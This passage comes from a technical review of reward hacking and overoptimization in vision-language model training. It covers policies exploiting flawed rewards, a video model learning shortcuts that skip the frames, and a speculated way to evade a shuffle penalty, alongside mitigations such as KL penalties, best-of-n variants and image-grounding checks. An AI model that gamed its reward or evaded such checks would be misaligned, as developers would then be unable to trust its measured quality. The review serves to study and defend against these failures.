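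The judge would also count poor answers that the model would have given without reinforcement learning, so the hacking rate alone doesn't show that the training caused the failures. Yao and colleagues therefore looked separately at answers that earned a higher training reward than the earlier model's. In four of their settings, hacking was more common among these answers than overall, so the gains in reward went disproportionately to bad answers. The falling grades under the outcome-only reward are more direct evidence of harm.

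Adding borderline questions raised the 2B model's hacking rate under the outcome-only reward from 42.6 to 48.1 percent. The increase is unsurprising because the reward gave 2 points for refusing such a question and 0.5 for answering it. On a separate chart task, a reward for correct formatting alone grew to 4.7 times its starting value, while accuracy grew to only 1.1 times its starting value.

The evidence-aware reward did worse than the answer-aware one at every size, although it used more information about the image. Matching keywords is a poor check of visual evidence, because a policy can earn credit by listing objects without using them to answer the question. It can also lose points for a true statement if it writes "motorbike" where the list has "motorcycle". On the chart task, the researchers had Qwen3-VL-235B check the evidence instead, and the hacking rate fell from 10.0 to 8.5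 percent. They conclude that visual evidence helps only if the check is reliable. That is plausible, but they tried the two checks on different tasks, and on charts they used the same model to supply the training reward and to judge the results, which would tend to favor the policy trained with it.

Yao and colleagues also compared three algorithms under a deliberately absurd reward, which gave 5 points for one exact refusal phrase, 1 point for other replies containing "sorry" or "cannot", and −1 for everything else. The algorithms were GRPO; RLOO, which compares each answer's reward with the average of the others in its group; and DAPO, a variant of GRPO with different clipping. For models of 2B to 8B parameters, GRPO's hacking rate stayed between 48 and 53 percent and RLOO's was 67 to 68 percent. DAPO's fell from 67.2 percent at 2B to 45.5 percent at 8B.

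They say GRPO did better because it divides by the standard deviation, which dampens extreme rewards. If one answer in a group of eight uses the phrase and the rest earn −1, that answer's advantage is 2.65 under GRPO and 6 under RLOO. But GRPO was also the slowest to reach a high reward, so it may have been at an earlier stage of the same process. Comparing the algorithms at equal reward, as Gao and colleagues did with their two techniques, would help settle this.

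### Right answers without watching the video

A model can learn shortcuts even from an accurate reward if the reward covers only the final answer. Xu (2026), in *When Does a Video-Language Model Stop Watching?*, trained Qwen3-VL-8B with a GRPO-style method to answer questions about videos. A correct answer earned 90 percent of the reward, and the right format earned the other 10 percent. The test set had 640 multiple-choice questions about the order of events. Xu asked each question twice, once with the frames in order and once with them shuffled, and recorded how often the answer stayed the same. A model that relies on the order of events should often change its answer when the frames are shuffled.

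Before training had much effect, about 75 to 78 percent of answers stayed the same after shuffling. The share jumped to 91 percent between roughly steps 16 and 24, and a second run with a different random seed gave nearly the same curve. Xu then added a penalty of strength $\lambda$ for every answer that was both correct and unaffected by shuffling.

| Penalty strength | Answers unaffected by shuffling | Accuracy |
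|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91% | 82% |
| 1 | 67% | 61% |
| 2 | 48% | 55% |

With a penalty strength of 1, the shortcut first grew almost as strong as it did without the penalty and weakened only later. Xu also tested the effect of timing by applying the same penalty for 50 steps from three points in the unpenalized run. The penalty reduced the share of unaffected answers to 60 percent when applied before the jump, but left the share at 78 to 88 percent when applied after it.

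Xu interprets the drop in accuracy as the model losing answers it had got right without watching the video, but the penalty may also have contributed. At a strength of 1, a correct answer that stays the same when the frames are shuffled earns nothing, while a wrong answer in the right format earns 0.1. The policy therefore earns more by answering wrongly when a question can be answered from a single frame. It could also avoid the penalty by detecting that the frames are out of order and changing its answer at random, which would be a new hack. The experiment covers only one model and one form of penalty, but the early jump suggests that developers should look for shortcuts from the first few dozen steps.

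### Penalizing divergence

The KL penalty, the usual safeguard in reinforcement learning, penalizes the policy for moving away from its starting point, whether it moves towards better answers or towards an exploit. When Gao and colleagues varied the penalty, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, so a stronger penalty had the same effect as stopping earlier. They caution that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. Yao and colleagues' policies hacked their rewards despite a penalty of 0.04.

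Stopping early works only if the developer can tell when quality has peaked, and the reward being optimized can't show this. Wang, Gan and colleagues kept the PPO policy with the highest reward on held-out prompts, which doesn't protect against overoptimization. This may be one reason PPO did so badly with some of their weaker reward models. A separate judge or a small set of new human comparisons would be a better guide to when to stop.

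DPO has the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits DPO-type training of text models, with GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score. Correcting for length didn't prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

Collecting new preference labels on the current policy's answers addresses the cause more directly, because the reward model is then trained on the kind of answers it has to score. If a developer retrains the reward model at $k$ evenly spaced points during training, Gao and colleagues' formula predicts an extra gain of $\beta d \ln k$. This assumes that the constants stay the same from round to round, which Gao and colleagues didn't test. The expense that deterred Sun and colleagues from this approach is still an obstacle for VLMs.

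### More cautious selection

With best-of-*n*, the simplest remedy is to use a smaller *n*. Other methods keep the same number of samples but rely less on the top reward score. All the tests below used text models.

Jinnai and colleagues add a bonus for answers that resemble the other samples:

$$y = \arg\max_{y_i} \left[ r(x, y_i) + \beta \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \mathrm{sim}(y_i, y_j) \right]$$

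An embedding model, which turns each text into a vector, measures the similarity. The idea is that the reward model is more likely to misjudge an answer that is far from all the others. The drawback of using a KL penalty here instead is that, for a single answer, it depends on the probability of the exact wording, so two sentences that differ by one contraction can get quite different penalties. The method has to compare every pair of samples, which means 8,128 pairs for 128 answers. A developer also has to tune $\beta$ on examples with a better measure of quality, though ten examples were enough to beat plain best-of-*n*.

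*Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025), a later study by some of the same researchers, compared several variants with plain best-of-128, using a stronger reward model to decide which answer was better. The table shows results for two of the reward models used for selection, on prompts that test whether a model avoids harmful answers.

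| | SHP-Large | RM-Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the stronger reward model | 0.09 | 0.60 |
| Win rate of one random sample | 52.7% | 7.1% |
| Win rate with similarity bonus | 62.2% | 49.9% |
| Win rate with KL penalty | 46.9% | 47.4% |
| Win rate with length term | 54.8% | 51.6% |

The similarity bonus helped most when the reward model was so poor that a random sample beat best-of-128. With the better reward model it made no difference. Its win rate was between 49.0 and 52.5 percent in 13 of the 15 combinations of reward model and dataset. The KL version never did better than plain best-of-*n*.

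The length term, which subtracts $\beta$ divided by the number of tokens, takes little compute and did about as well as the similarity bonus in most cases. But it favours longer answers, which may increase hallucination in VLMs. The similarity bonus could also cause errors in VLMs. In the motorcycle example, about 15 of 16 samples describe a rider, so the bonus would count against the one correct reply.

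Soft best-of-*n* also draws *n* answers, but picks one at random with probability proportional to $e^{r/\lambda}$. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, it becomes ordinary best-of-*n*, and with a very large $\lambda$ it picks almost uniformly at random. Suppose there are two answers, an accurate description that scores 2.0 and one with an invented dog that scores 2.2. Best-of-*n* always returns the one with the dog. Soft best-of-*n* returns it 60 percent of the time with $\lambda = 0.5$ and 88 percent with $\lambda = 0.1$. The randomness reduces the effect of small scoring errors, but it helps little if the reward model overrates an answer by several points.

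*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* proved that as *n* grows, this procedure approaches the optimal policy for reinforcement learning with $\beta = \lambda$, and that the remaining divergence shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. For rewards between 0 and 1, the divergence is at most $\epsilon$ if $\lambda$ is at least $1/\ln(1 + 4n\epsilon)$. With 16 samples and $\epsilon = 0.1$, that threshold is about 0.5. A developer can therefore try different penalty strengths without training a policy for each, but the procedure, like the optimal policy, tends to favor badly overrated answers.

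Khalaf and colleagues reach nearly the same policy by drawing a random number of answers, one plus a Poisson-distributed number, and keeping the best. Their algorithm, HedgeTune, finds the value of *n* or $\lambda$ at which true quality peaks. It requires answers with known true quality, which means new human judgments for open-ended requests about images.

In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) argue that keeping the whole distribution close to the base policy is too conservative, because it holds back good unusual answers along with bad ones. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features for typical answers. The network predicts poorly on answers unlike its training data, so they subtract a multiple of its prediction error from the reward. The table shows accuracy when selecting among 512 answers from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model.

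| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 71.5% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| Reward model minus prediction error | 81.1% | 10.1% | 11.0% |
| Lowest prediction error alone | 80.3% | 11.9% | 22.1% |

On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, plain best-of-*n* peaked at 79.3 percent before falling to 71.5. The correction removed most of that decline and raised the peak to 82.6 percent. On the other two tests, ignoring the reward model altogether worked even better, so part of the benefit came from relying less on a reward model that was poorly suited to those tasks. The correction should catch exploits that look unusual, but it would probably miss an ordinary visual hallucination, such as an invented rider on a motorcycle, because that is a typical thing for a VLM to write.

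### Grounding the reward in the image

Improving the reward itself, for example by reweighting training pairs or using Sun and colleagues' captions, can deal with such typical mistakes. In Yao and colleagues' experiments, the answer-aware reward reduced the 2B model's reward hacking more than moving to a 4B policy did.

None of this makes a reward safe to optimize without limit, since the 32B model's answers got worse under the answer-aware reward. A developer can at least check for the visual failure before training, with little compute, by scoring the same answers with the right image, with no image and with an unrelated one. Li, Lin and colleagues' merged reward model fell from 59.7 to 44.5 percent on VL-RewardBench when the images were removed, which suggests it had been using them. If a reward model's rankings barely change when the image does, neither best-of-n selection nor training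 with that model can make a policy's answers more faithful to the image.
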